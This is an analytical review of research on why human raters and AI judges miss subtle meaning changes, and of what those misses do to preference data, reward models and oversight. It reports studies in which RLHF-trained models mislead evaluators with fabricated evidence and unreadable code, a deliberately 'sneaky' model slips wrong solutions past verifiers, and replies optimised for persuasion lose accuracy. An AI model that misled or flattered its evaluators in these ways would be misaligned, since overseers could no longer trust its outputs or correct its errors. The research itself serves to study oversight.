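The checklist required judges to examine factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope, and causation. It also required them to reject a passage if the certainty changed, even if the topic and gist matched. Using the checklist reduced false approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points. Because the checklist both directed attention to certain words and set a stricter standard, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

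The reduction also doesn't show how well the judges distinguished real changes from harmless rewording, because a judge that rejected every rewritten passage would have had no false approvals. Kaliutau included one harmless version of each passage, which differed only by a heading, and judges nearly always accepted it. But GLM wrongly rejected 8 of 77 such versions when it had the checklist, and none of the harmless versions was a full paraphrase, so the audit doesn't measure how often judges with the checklist would reject a faithful rewrite.

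Many of the rewrites may also have contained unplanned changes in meaning. A judge could have rejected a passage because of an unplanned change and still received credit for catching the planted one. Rewording and unplanned changes therefore both contribute to the measured effect.

Other limits affect how widely the result applies. The four judges were relatively small models, one of them wrote all the rewrites, and one curator chose the planted changes. Only three of the eight comparisons met the preset standards for complete data and correct answers on the control passages. However, every effect pointed the same way whatever values the missing answers took, so missing answers can't explain the direction of the results.

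The audit included neither the leading AI models nor human raters. Without a checklist, stronger models might approve fewer changes, but they could also apply the same loose standard, as DeepSeek did when it identified the change but dismissed it.

People might use the checklist differently from a model. Applying seven checks to each sentence of a ten-sentence summary takes 70 comparisons, and a tired rater could easily skim the last few. But a checklist could help people who notice a change and think it too small to report. A direct test would give people the same passages with and without the checklist, and include faithful paraphrases to count false alarms.

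### Testing an AI judge against human labels

Before replacing raters with an AI model, researchers usually compare its answers with human labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a formal test. It requires at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater and measure how well that rater's labels match the others' labels on each item.
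2. Measure how well the AI's labels match the same group.
3. Count how often the AI matches at least as well as the rater who was left out, and how often the rater matches at least as well as the AI.
4. Repeat for every rater. The AI passes if it does well enough against at least half of them.

Because AI labels are cheaper, the AI can pass with a lower count than the rater's. The suggested allowance is 10 percentage points when the AI is compared with crowd workers, 15 with skilled annotators and 20 with experts.

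Suppose three raters all approve a passage in which "may" has become "will", and an AI judge is compared with one of them on how well each agrees with the other two. If the judge also approves the passage, it ties with that rater, and the tie counts in its favour. If it correctly flags the change, it agrees with neither of the other two and loses the comparison.

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as "changed" and "unchanged", a judge that reproduces the raters' majority vote gets a perfect score on the test. If that majority catches only 35% of some kind of change, the judge will miss the other 65% and still get a perfect score.

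Another problem is that when changes are rare, a program that approves everything can pass the test without detecting any of them. Suppose one passage in ten has changed, and each rater catches 60% of changes and wrongly flags 10% of unchanged passages. The program would match the remaining raters at least as well as the left-out rater does on 97.8% of passages, while the left-out rater would match them at least as well as the program does on only 91.8%. The program scores higher because most of the disagreements that decide the comparison arise when just one rater wrongly flags a passage. With the usual allowance, it would probably pass a test of 100 passages.

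A similar problem appears in the SummEval data, where human raters gave summaries the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, did far better on this test than stronger models, although its scores across the whole dataset barely correlated with the human raters' scores. Calderon and colleagues recommend giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

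### Newer tests keep the same reference

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI can replace a human rater when different people label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the AI's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, before and after the replacement. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by at most a tenth. If human alpha is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so alpha with the AI may fall to 0.56. The AI must stay within that limit with statistical confidence.

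Because alpha corrects for chance, this version is less likely to pass a program that always gives the same answer. In simulations, such a program passed at most 32% of the time, and only when human agreement was close to zero.

Results on real tasks were mixed. Omar and colleagues tested 18 AI models on up to 20 datasets each, and 35.3% of the model-dataset combinations passed. Choosing each model's best prompting method raised this to 47.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, while two versions of GPT-5.6 passed on 8 and 9 of 17. These models are stronger than Kaliutau's judges, but their tasks, which included detecting irony, rating summaries and choosing preferred images, did not involve finding planted changes to qualifiers.

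The test works well when human raters are mostly right. One dataset of labelled photographs had correct answers separate from the raters' labels, and the human raters were 94% accurate. Of 45 combinations of model and prompting method, 9 were at least that accurate, and 8 of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test is less reliable when people make the same errors. In a simulation where people who erred often chose the same wrong answer, a more accurate AI passed about 91% of the time, compared with 98% in the standard simulation. The simulated people still gave the correct label at least half the time, but most raters may miss the same subtle meaning change, so the majority label can be wrong. Omar and colleagues state that the test can't detect errors that an AI shares with the human annotators. This limit applies to any test that uses human labels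 as its reference.

The test is also unreliable when agreement among human raters is low. When human alpha was below 0.05, an AI that answered at random passed in 62% to 92% of simulations, so the researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Crowd workers checking news summaries for distorted information had an alpha of 0.19, so this kind of task can fall below the minimum.

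The DeepMind study also depends on human labels, because it treated the labels of high-quality human raters as the correct answers. It therefore counted the AI's verdict as correct when the AI and the raters both accepted a false sentence, and as an error when only the AI labeled it false.

Checking the passages that only the AI flagged would reveal some of the meaning changes that human raters missed, but measuring how many both missed requires planting known changes in the text.

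## What missed changes do to preference data

A rater who misses a changed word when checking a translation leaves it unmarked, but one who misses it when comparing two answers still has to pick an answer, and that choice goes into the preference data. If the answer with the error reads better, the rater may choose it.

### From one choice to a reward score

Suppose a patient asks an AI system to explain a discharge letter warning that a fever may return. Answer A keeps "may", while Answer B changes it to "will" but is better organised and more direct. A rater reads both, doesn't notice the changed verb and picks B. The developer stores the patient's question with B as the chosen answer and A as the rejected one.

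A reward model learns from many thousands of such records. It gives each answer a score, r, and developers commonly convert scores into predicted choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) ÷ [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 point predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points predicts 88%.

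Training adjusts the scores to reduce this quantity, added up over all records:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the model starts by scoring A at 0.5 and B at 0.2, it gives the rater's choice of B a probability of 43%, for a loss of 0.85. Training then raises B's score and lowers A's, and it shifts the scores of similar answers too. Over many pairs like this one, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals w, the share of raters who chose A:

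r_A − r_B = ln[w ÷ (1 − w)]

The reward model therefore learns how often this kind of answer wins, whatever the raters' reasons. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the same labelled pairs without a reward model.

### When one answer contains a subtle error

Let d be the probability that a rater notices the error and picks the accurate answer because of it. Raters who don't notice choose on style, which here means everything else about the answers, such as length, layout and confidence. They pick the accurate answer with probability s. The accurate answer then wins with probability

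w = d + (1 − d)s

In the fever example, s is below one half because B reads better. The table assumes s = 0.3.

| Raters who notice the error (d) | Accurate answer wins (w) | Its lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 60% | 72% | 0.94 |
| 80% | 86% | 1.82 |

The accurate answer loses on average when d is below (0.5 − s) ÷ (1 − s), which is about 0.29 here. If its disadvantage in style is milder, with s = 0.4, the threshold is 0.17. The threshold never exceeds 0.5, so if most raters notice the error, the accurate answer wins on average however badly it reads.

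Collecting more labels doesn't help a project that is below the threshold, because it only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. At d = 0.2, the accurate answer would still win by chance in about one in ten batches of 100 labels, but in fewer than one in 10,000 batches of 1,000.

This reversal occurs only if raters who miss the error tend to prefer the flawed answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which a rater either judges a pair carefully or flips a coin. Coin flips correspond to s = 0.5, so the accurate answer wins at least half the time, and this carelessness shrinks the gap in reward but can't reverse it.

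The calculation also assumes that nobody mistakes the accurate answer's "may" for an error, that raters judge independently, and that an answer's style doesn't affect whether they notice its errors. A rater who sees the change but thinks it trivial counts as not noticing. The calculation treats pairs like this one in isolation, whereas a real dataset also contains pairs with obvious errors. A capable reward model might learn from those to penalise unsupported claims in general, including some that raters missed.

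A small gap in reward can also grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a bias in raters' choices becomes a bias in the trained model. It focuses on models that agree with users' false beliefs, but part of the mathematics applies to any behaviour. In the paper's idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the untrained model writes "will" half the time, and the reward for "will" is 0.24 higher than for the alternative. Training with β = 1 raises the share of "will" to 56%, the same as the share of raters who chose it. With β = 5 the share is 77%, and with β = 10 it is 92%. If the untrained model almost never wrote "will", training would have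 little to amplify. Experiments with trained models are needed to show whether real models come to exploit what raters miss.

### How often raters notice, and what else sways them

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested both parts of the model. Crowd workers marked ten types of error in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. AI models had written most of these, and the rest were reference texts from existing datasets. Other workers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and inconsistencies with information in the request lowered it much less. An altered qualifier in a summary would count as an inconsistency.

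These weights could mean that people cared little about accuracy or that they missed the errors. A further experiment suggests that missed errors are at least part of the explanation. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively, then checked 300 examples themselves for each error type. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones.

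Crowd workers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. This suggests that adding "may" to an accurate answer could lose it votes, even among raters who are trying to judge accuracy. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels aren't neutral, but those labels are a better guide to the number of errors than the crowd workers' reports.

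Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, though this may be partly because people perceive good answers as more assertive. At comparable quality scores, Llama 2, the model trained with a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the others. Hosking and colleagues treat this difference as preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

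A newer test used planted errors, which allows a rough estimate of d. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had one model write two answers to each of 100 factual questions, then put one to three wrong numbers, names or dates into one of the answers. Three people judged every pair. They called 18% a tie, and when they chose, they picked the accurate answer 77% of the time.

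Because the same model wrote both answers in a similar style, a rater who noticed nothing would probably have chosen at random. About 63% of judgements were right and 19% were wrong. If the wrong judgements were all guesses, about as many of the right ones were lucky guesses, which leaves 44% of judgements in which the rater detected something. At that rate, an accurate answer would win 61% of the time with s = 0.3, and it would win less than half the time only if s fell below about 0.11.

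These errors were probably easier to catch than a changed qualifier. In some pairs the answers openly contradicted each other, as when one gave the Leaning Tower of Pisa nine storeys and the other eight. The raters also had up to three errors to find, but they had no source text to check against. The 0.2 in the worked example is therefore an assumption about subtler changes, which this test did not measure.

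Evidence is mixed on whether style sways raters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are tired or struggle to evaluate the content may simply prefer the longer answer. But when NVIDIA asked raters to explain their choices, only 5.9% of the explanations mentioned stylistic factors. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which reports the figure, attributes it to NVIDIA's instructions to focus on substance. Those instructions may well have worked, but written reasons are weak evidence because people can be unaware of what swayed them. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers favoured the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings over the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position.

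Reward models penalise hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, most near the top of a standard benchmark. When the correct answer began with words like "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Among wrong answers, all five scored the direct version higher than the hedged one. The study doesn't trace the penalty to particular labels, so missed errors are only one possible cause, and raters may also like direct answers. Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty without new labels by finding the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging and removing it. Developers can only make this kind of correction if they know which bias to look for.

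### Agreement in preference datasets

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, is an early preference dataset that researchers still use. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) notes that the dataset's raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. Wu's own participants matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. More recent projects report higher agreement. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with one another on close to 80% of 300 pairs, above the 60% to 75% that the paper gives as a benchmark.

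Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In MultiPref, a 2024 dataset, two crowd workers and two screened experts labeled each of 10,461 pairs. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time, including cases where only one of them called a tie. On 2,885 pairs, probably among the easier ones, the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. Jha found that the two groups still chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these.

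Switching from crowd to expert labels left MultiPref's ranking of six AI models unchanged, because most of the differences between the two sets of labels cancelled out. Jha calculates that a ranking of ten models would have an 86% chance of changing. A reward model trains on individual labels, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that its training data is accurate.

Some of the highest agreement figures come from datasets built by removing conflicting ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024), also from NVIDIA, reported an initial kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness, which rose to 0.706 after the team kept only the three most similar of up to five ratings and had people review them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a similar filter on more than 40,000 pairs, dropped pairs whose three closest ratings were still far apart, and reported a kappa of 0.890.

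Keeping only the most similar ratings raises agreement even if the raters don't read the outputs. If five raters choose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three will always match, so keeping the closest three produces perfect agreement. The effect is weaker for Wang and colleagues because they used a six-step scale and sometimes had only three raters. They also screened and trained their raters. Still, the 0.890 describes only the ratings they kept, so it can't show how often the original raters agreed.

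The filter can also remove the rating of the one person who caught an error. On the HelpSteer3 scale, −3 means that the first answer is much better and +1 that the second is slightly better. Suppose one of five raters notices that the second answer changed "may" to "will" and gives −3, while the other four miss the change and give +1. The average of all five ratings rounds to 0, and Wang and colleagues leave such ties out of reward-model training. But if they keep only the three closest ratings, all three favor the second answer.

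### Swapped choices

Wu's study, published in March 2026, tested whether raters would notice that their choice had been reversed. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers from the HH-RLHF dataset. After some of the choices, they were shown a new page with one answer labeled as their choice and asked to explain why it was better. On four of these pages per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

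Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none. One participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. When they were then shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

Many of the others were less clearly fooled. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant wrote that the answer was not the one they had selected. In 34.5% of cases, the participant's explanation fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they may have been writing from memory without reading the page closely. Another 35.5% of explanations were too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Only 21% clearly drew on the swapped answer. AI models did most of this sorting, with some manual checks.

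In each swap, the study replaced the chosen answer with a separately written one, so it doesn't measure how often raters miss a changed word. Participants also had to remember the original, which was no longer on screen, whereas raters comparing answers can look back and forth between them. Because the swap happened after the choice, the result doesn't show that the choice was careless. But it suggests that asking raters to justify their choices afterwards is a weak check on the labels, since people can give plausible reasons for an answer they rejected.

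### Swapped labels

In a separate experiment, Wu trained two reward models on 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs after reversing some of the labels at random. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model picked the human-preferred answer in test pairs only 0.9 percentage points less often. With 30% reversed, it did so 4.5 points less often. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when 16% of the labels were reversed, and for the larger one, when 33% were.

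The Bradley-Terry formula explains why accuracy can stay high while the gap in reward between answers shrinks. If 72% of raters prefer an answer and someone reverses 30% of the labels at random, the answer still wins 59% of the records, but its lead in reward falls from 0.94 to 0.36. A developer who checks only whether the better answer scores higher would see little sign of damage.

Reversing labels on close pairs did much more harm. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in three ways and counted how often the smaller model, trained on the altered labels, ordered test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels.

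| Labels reversed | Test pairs in a different order |
|---|---|
| A random 30% | 20% |
| The 30% with the clearest preferences | 23% |
| The 30% with the closest preferences | 40% |
| A random 50%, which leaves no information | 44% |

This may be because more records contradict a wrong label on a clear pair than on a close one. The result matters for subtle meaning changes because two answers that differ mainly in one qualifier are likely to be close.

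Wu also had the corrupted reward models select the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were reversed, the uncorrupted reward model scored the selected answers no higher than random ones, but the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Its scores had also come to depend more on length.

These reward models were small, and Wu suggests that larger ones may tolerate more errors. But the experiment may also understate the harm from missed changes, because Wu reversed labels in both directions, while raters who overlook overstated claims would mostly err in favour of the overstated output.

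### Inconsistent ratings and different values

In the worked model, raters would prefer the accurate answer if they noticed the error. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), questions whether raters always have a preference to record. In one existing dataset, a rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, a rater gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, though the requests differed mainly in their technical wording.

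Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's harm scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. With only three pairs, the exact rate means little. Some differences may also be legitimate, because a careful rater may have noticed a detail that the researchers missed.

Less consistent raters also tended to consider requests less harmful, and removing these raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Averaging more of the same ratings would not remove this bias. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

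Disagreement can also come from different values or points of view. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but the wider Malaysia was formed in 1963, and a person's region and history may affect which answer seems right. In the study, three people from a group of 20 Malaysians judged each of 107 questions, and they could accept as many of the three AI answers as they liked. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that most raters accepted.

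That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, as some participants defended a discarded answer on coherent local or cultural grounds.

When an explanation of a letter changes "may" to "will", raters can check the letter to see which version is faithful, but they can still reasonably disagree about which answer they would rather receive. A single question about which answer is better mixes faithfulness with preference. Conflicting preferences can harm a reward model even when each is sincere. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, found that combining pairs with opposite preferences tended to make the models learn superficial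 patterns such as text format. Stating the intended preference for each pair helped avoid this.

### Better ways to collect preferences

A tie option lets raters who see no difference in accuracy say so instead of voting for the better style. Suppose a developer leaves ties out of training. In the example with d = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the accurate answer would win half of the remaining votes if raters who missed the error called a tie 37.5% of the time, and 53% if they did so half the time. But in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, raters who used ties more often agreed less with the consensus, which could mean that they were overlooking real differences. If the consensus follows style, though, a rater who calls a tie because they see no difference in accuracy will also agree with it less.

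Raters need to be able to mark a tie when they choose between outputs. Wang and colleagues' scale had no midpoint, so its ties came from averaging opposing votes. Dropping those ties could discard the pairs in which one rater had seen an error.

**Strength and confidence.** Asking raters how much better an answer is may help identify unstable choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for answers they had first called much better and 58.6% for those first called slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could be chance. The team tested its models only on the "much better" choices. Selecting choices this way could backfire for subtle errors, since a rater who notices one changed word may call the accurate answer only slightly better, while one who misses it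 may strongly prefer the other answer's style. Strength ratings also vary with raters' training. Wang and colleagues suspect that one of their two suppliers had taught its raters to give stronger judgements.

**Separate accuracy labels.** In *REPA* (2025), a Russian dataset, raters pick the better of two answers for each of ten error types and then overall. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter order for evaluating answers. Raters see a reference answer and judge correctness first, considering length, fluency and formatting only to break ties. They can also reply that both answers are bad or that they can't judge.

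This addresses the problem in the worked model most directly. If raters who miss an error report no difference in accuracy, nearly all the accuracy votes will favour the accurate answer, even when only 20% of raters notice the error. Most pairs would then yield no accuracy vote, so the data would cost more. The method also requires raters to judge accuracy separately from their general impression, which Hosking and colleagues found difficult for crowd workers. As an attention check, they included answers written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts independently of the request. Showing raters the source and asking which answer is more faithful to it should help, as should having them compare the answers side by side and mark errors before choosing.

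Taking a majority vote among several raters per pair makes the result worse when most individual votes are wrong, as it does with error marks. If the accurate answer wins 44% of individual votes, a majority of five independent raters picks it only 39% of the time. Extra raters are more useful if any one of them can report a specific error for somebody to check. If each rater has a 20% chance of noticing the error (d = 0.2), at least one of five independent raters would notice it 67% of the time. This requires keeping individual labels and comments, as Jha recommends, instead of only the winner.

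Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing raters some pairs twice and basing bonuses on how consistently they choose. That should expose raters who answer at random. But a rater who always picks the more confident answer would choose consistently, so the bonus could reward them even when they reject the more accurate answer.

Planted pairs could measure that habit. A project would first have raters compare two accurate answers that differ only in style, which gives s for the plainer one. It would then put a subtle error into the more attractive answer and measure w, the share of raters who pick the accurate one. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the detection rate:

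d = (w − s) ÷ (1 − s)

If the plainer answer wins 30% of the time without the error and 44% with it, d is 0.2. With 200 independent judgements of each kind, the margin of error on this estimate would be about 0.12. A planted "will" may also make the answer sound more confident, which would lower s and make detection look worse than it is.

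## How far human comparison can support oversight of AI systems

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it does, and correcting or stopping it when necessary. Without an answer key, people often compare outputs with each other or with their sources. Most of the hit rates and agreement figures so far come from outputs that nobody had optimised to satisfy raters. Training a model on human judgements favours outputs that raters approve, so the remaining errors are no longer a random sample.

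### How training selects the errors people miss

Suppose raters catch 90% of obvious meaning changes in a model's summaries but only 20% of subtle ones. The developer discards every summary that raters flag and trains the model on the rest, so that its new summaries contain each kind in the same proportion as the summaries that passed. The developer then repeats the process.

| Per 1,000 summaries | Obvious changes | Subtle changes | Share of all changes that raters catch |
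|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 55% |
| After one round | 11 | 90 | 28% |
| After two rounds | 1 | 74 | 21% |

The model has improved and now changes the meaning in 75 summaries instead of 200. But the raters' hit rate has fallen from 55% to 21%, although they read exactly as well as before, so they would catch only about 16 of the 75 changes. A developer who still assumed a hit rate of 55% would infer that there were 29 changes in total.

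This case is mild because the meaning changes don't make a summary more attractive. If the flawed version reads better, training on raters' preferences can make subtle meaning changes more common, as in the fever example.

Selecting AI replies for their effect on people can make them less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models discuss political issues with British adults. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's opinions, then used it to pick the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates at each turn. With open-source models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

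The inaccuracy looks like a by-product, because nobody had rewarded false claims, the selected replies contained more factual claims overall, and instructing a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. The effect was small, and participants were reacting to an argument rather than checking it against a source.

### Human evaluators before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people who were asked to check model outputs in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the question-answering task, 35 freelancers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people far longer to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten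 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

The researchers trained small models with RLHF. For question answering, the reward came from either a task-specific model trained to imitate people's verdicts on earlier arguments or a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed its two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. For 250 questions per task, the evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

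| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after its training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators' error rate was 58.5%, worse than random guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since evaluators spent the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and their time on programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds.

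The trained models' wrong answers came with more convincing fabricated evidence and fewer contradictions. Their programs were harder to read, which led evaluators to rely more on running tests. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct outputs. These models got better at the tasks, and acceptance of their wrong outputs rose much less.

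### What the critics found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and reran part of the experiment. Their critique appeared in the blog track of ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

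A model trained this way usually can't work out the right answer, and the reward model can't identify it either, so the model can only learn to sound right. In the critics' reproduction of the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the set-up also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

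The critics then reran the question-answering task with the general reward. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result.

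Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task or the task-specific reward, which produced the rise from 42.9% to 58.5%. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and question only how strong that incentive is in standard RLHF. They report that the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic because human evaluators often can't check everything either.

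The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces effects of this size, but people did accept more wrong outputs from these particular trained models. The programming result holds up somewhat better, because about two-thirds of the problems were intact and a wrong program could satisfy what the reward measured. But nobody has shown how much of the increase in accepted wrong programs would remain with complete problems and a longer output limit.

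The disputed design is still relevant to raters who compare texts, because a reward model that is not given the story is in the same position as a rater who never opens the source. The rerun suggests that giving the judge the source can make accuracy easier to learn than persuasion. Whether this works for a changed qualifier depends on whether the judge checks it against the source.

### Newer experiments on people and AI judges

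Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution to a school maths problem. When the researchers trained a model only to reach correct answers, its solutions became harder for the contractors to judge. They then trained a model to play two roles, both rewarded for convincing a small AI verifier. In the helpful role, the model had to convince it of correct solutions, and people found these easier to judge as training went on. In the "sneaky" role, it had to convince the verifier of wrong solutions, and its mistakes became more subtle, so people caught fewer of them.

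The sneaky result comes from a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed, and they deliberately trained the model to deceive. Even so, it suggests that people can also miss errors selected to get past an AI judge. Training a model in the helpful role may be a remedy, although the model trained this way solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness.

Training can also select for convincing errors when AI does all the judging. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on school maths using verdicts from an AI judge that had no reference answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors, so replacing human raters with several AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

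Other researchers have tried to improve human judgement with debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with 507 people in five experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Votes among several judges, weighted by confidence or another measure, did best, going from 45.8% to 65.3%.

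The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, which left plenty of room for correction. They did not train the debaters against the judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate would still help if they had. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that in earlier human studies at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language, which is a particular concern when the dispute is about what a sentence means.

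People still catch errors that AI models miss. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including possibly deceptive answers and unsafe plans. Unaided groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a method that always chose theSonnet or group answer correctly would have reached 78.0%. The researchers deliberately picked tasks that were difficult for AI models, so the gain from combining human and AI judgements may be smaller in ordinary work.

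None of the methods they tested reliably captured that opportunity. On items that Sonnet got wrong, raters were right 36.7% of the time without help but only 20.6% when they saw several of Sonnet's candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when Gemini helped by splitting the task into smaller questions. With help, raters did better on items that the AI got right, so the overall averages largely hid these drops. The comparisons were not randomised, but the results fit what happened when fact-checkers saw an AI's verdict.

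### What a clean review proves

Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 300 outputs and find no meaning changes. If a share p of all outputs contain a change, and reviewers catch each change with probability H, their chance of finding none is

(1 − pH)³⁰⁰

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/300)) ÷ H ≈ 0.01 ÷ H

With n outputs instead of 300, the 0.01 becomes about 3 ÷ n.

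| Hit rate for this kind of change | Upper bound after 300 clean outputs | Clean outputs needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 500 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 20% | 6,000 |

Even if 60 of the 300 outputs contained a change, reviewers who catch 5% of changes would have about a one in twenty chance of finding none. A review that finds no changes can therefore be good evidence that swapped names are rare while providing almost no evidence about dropped exceptions.

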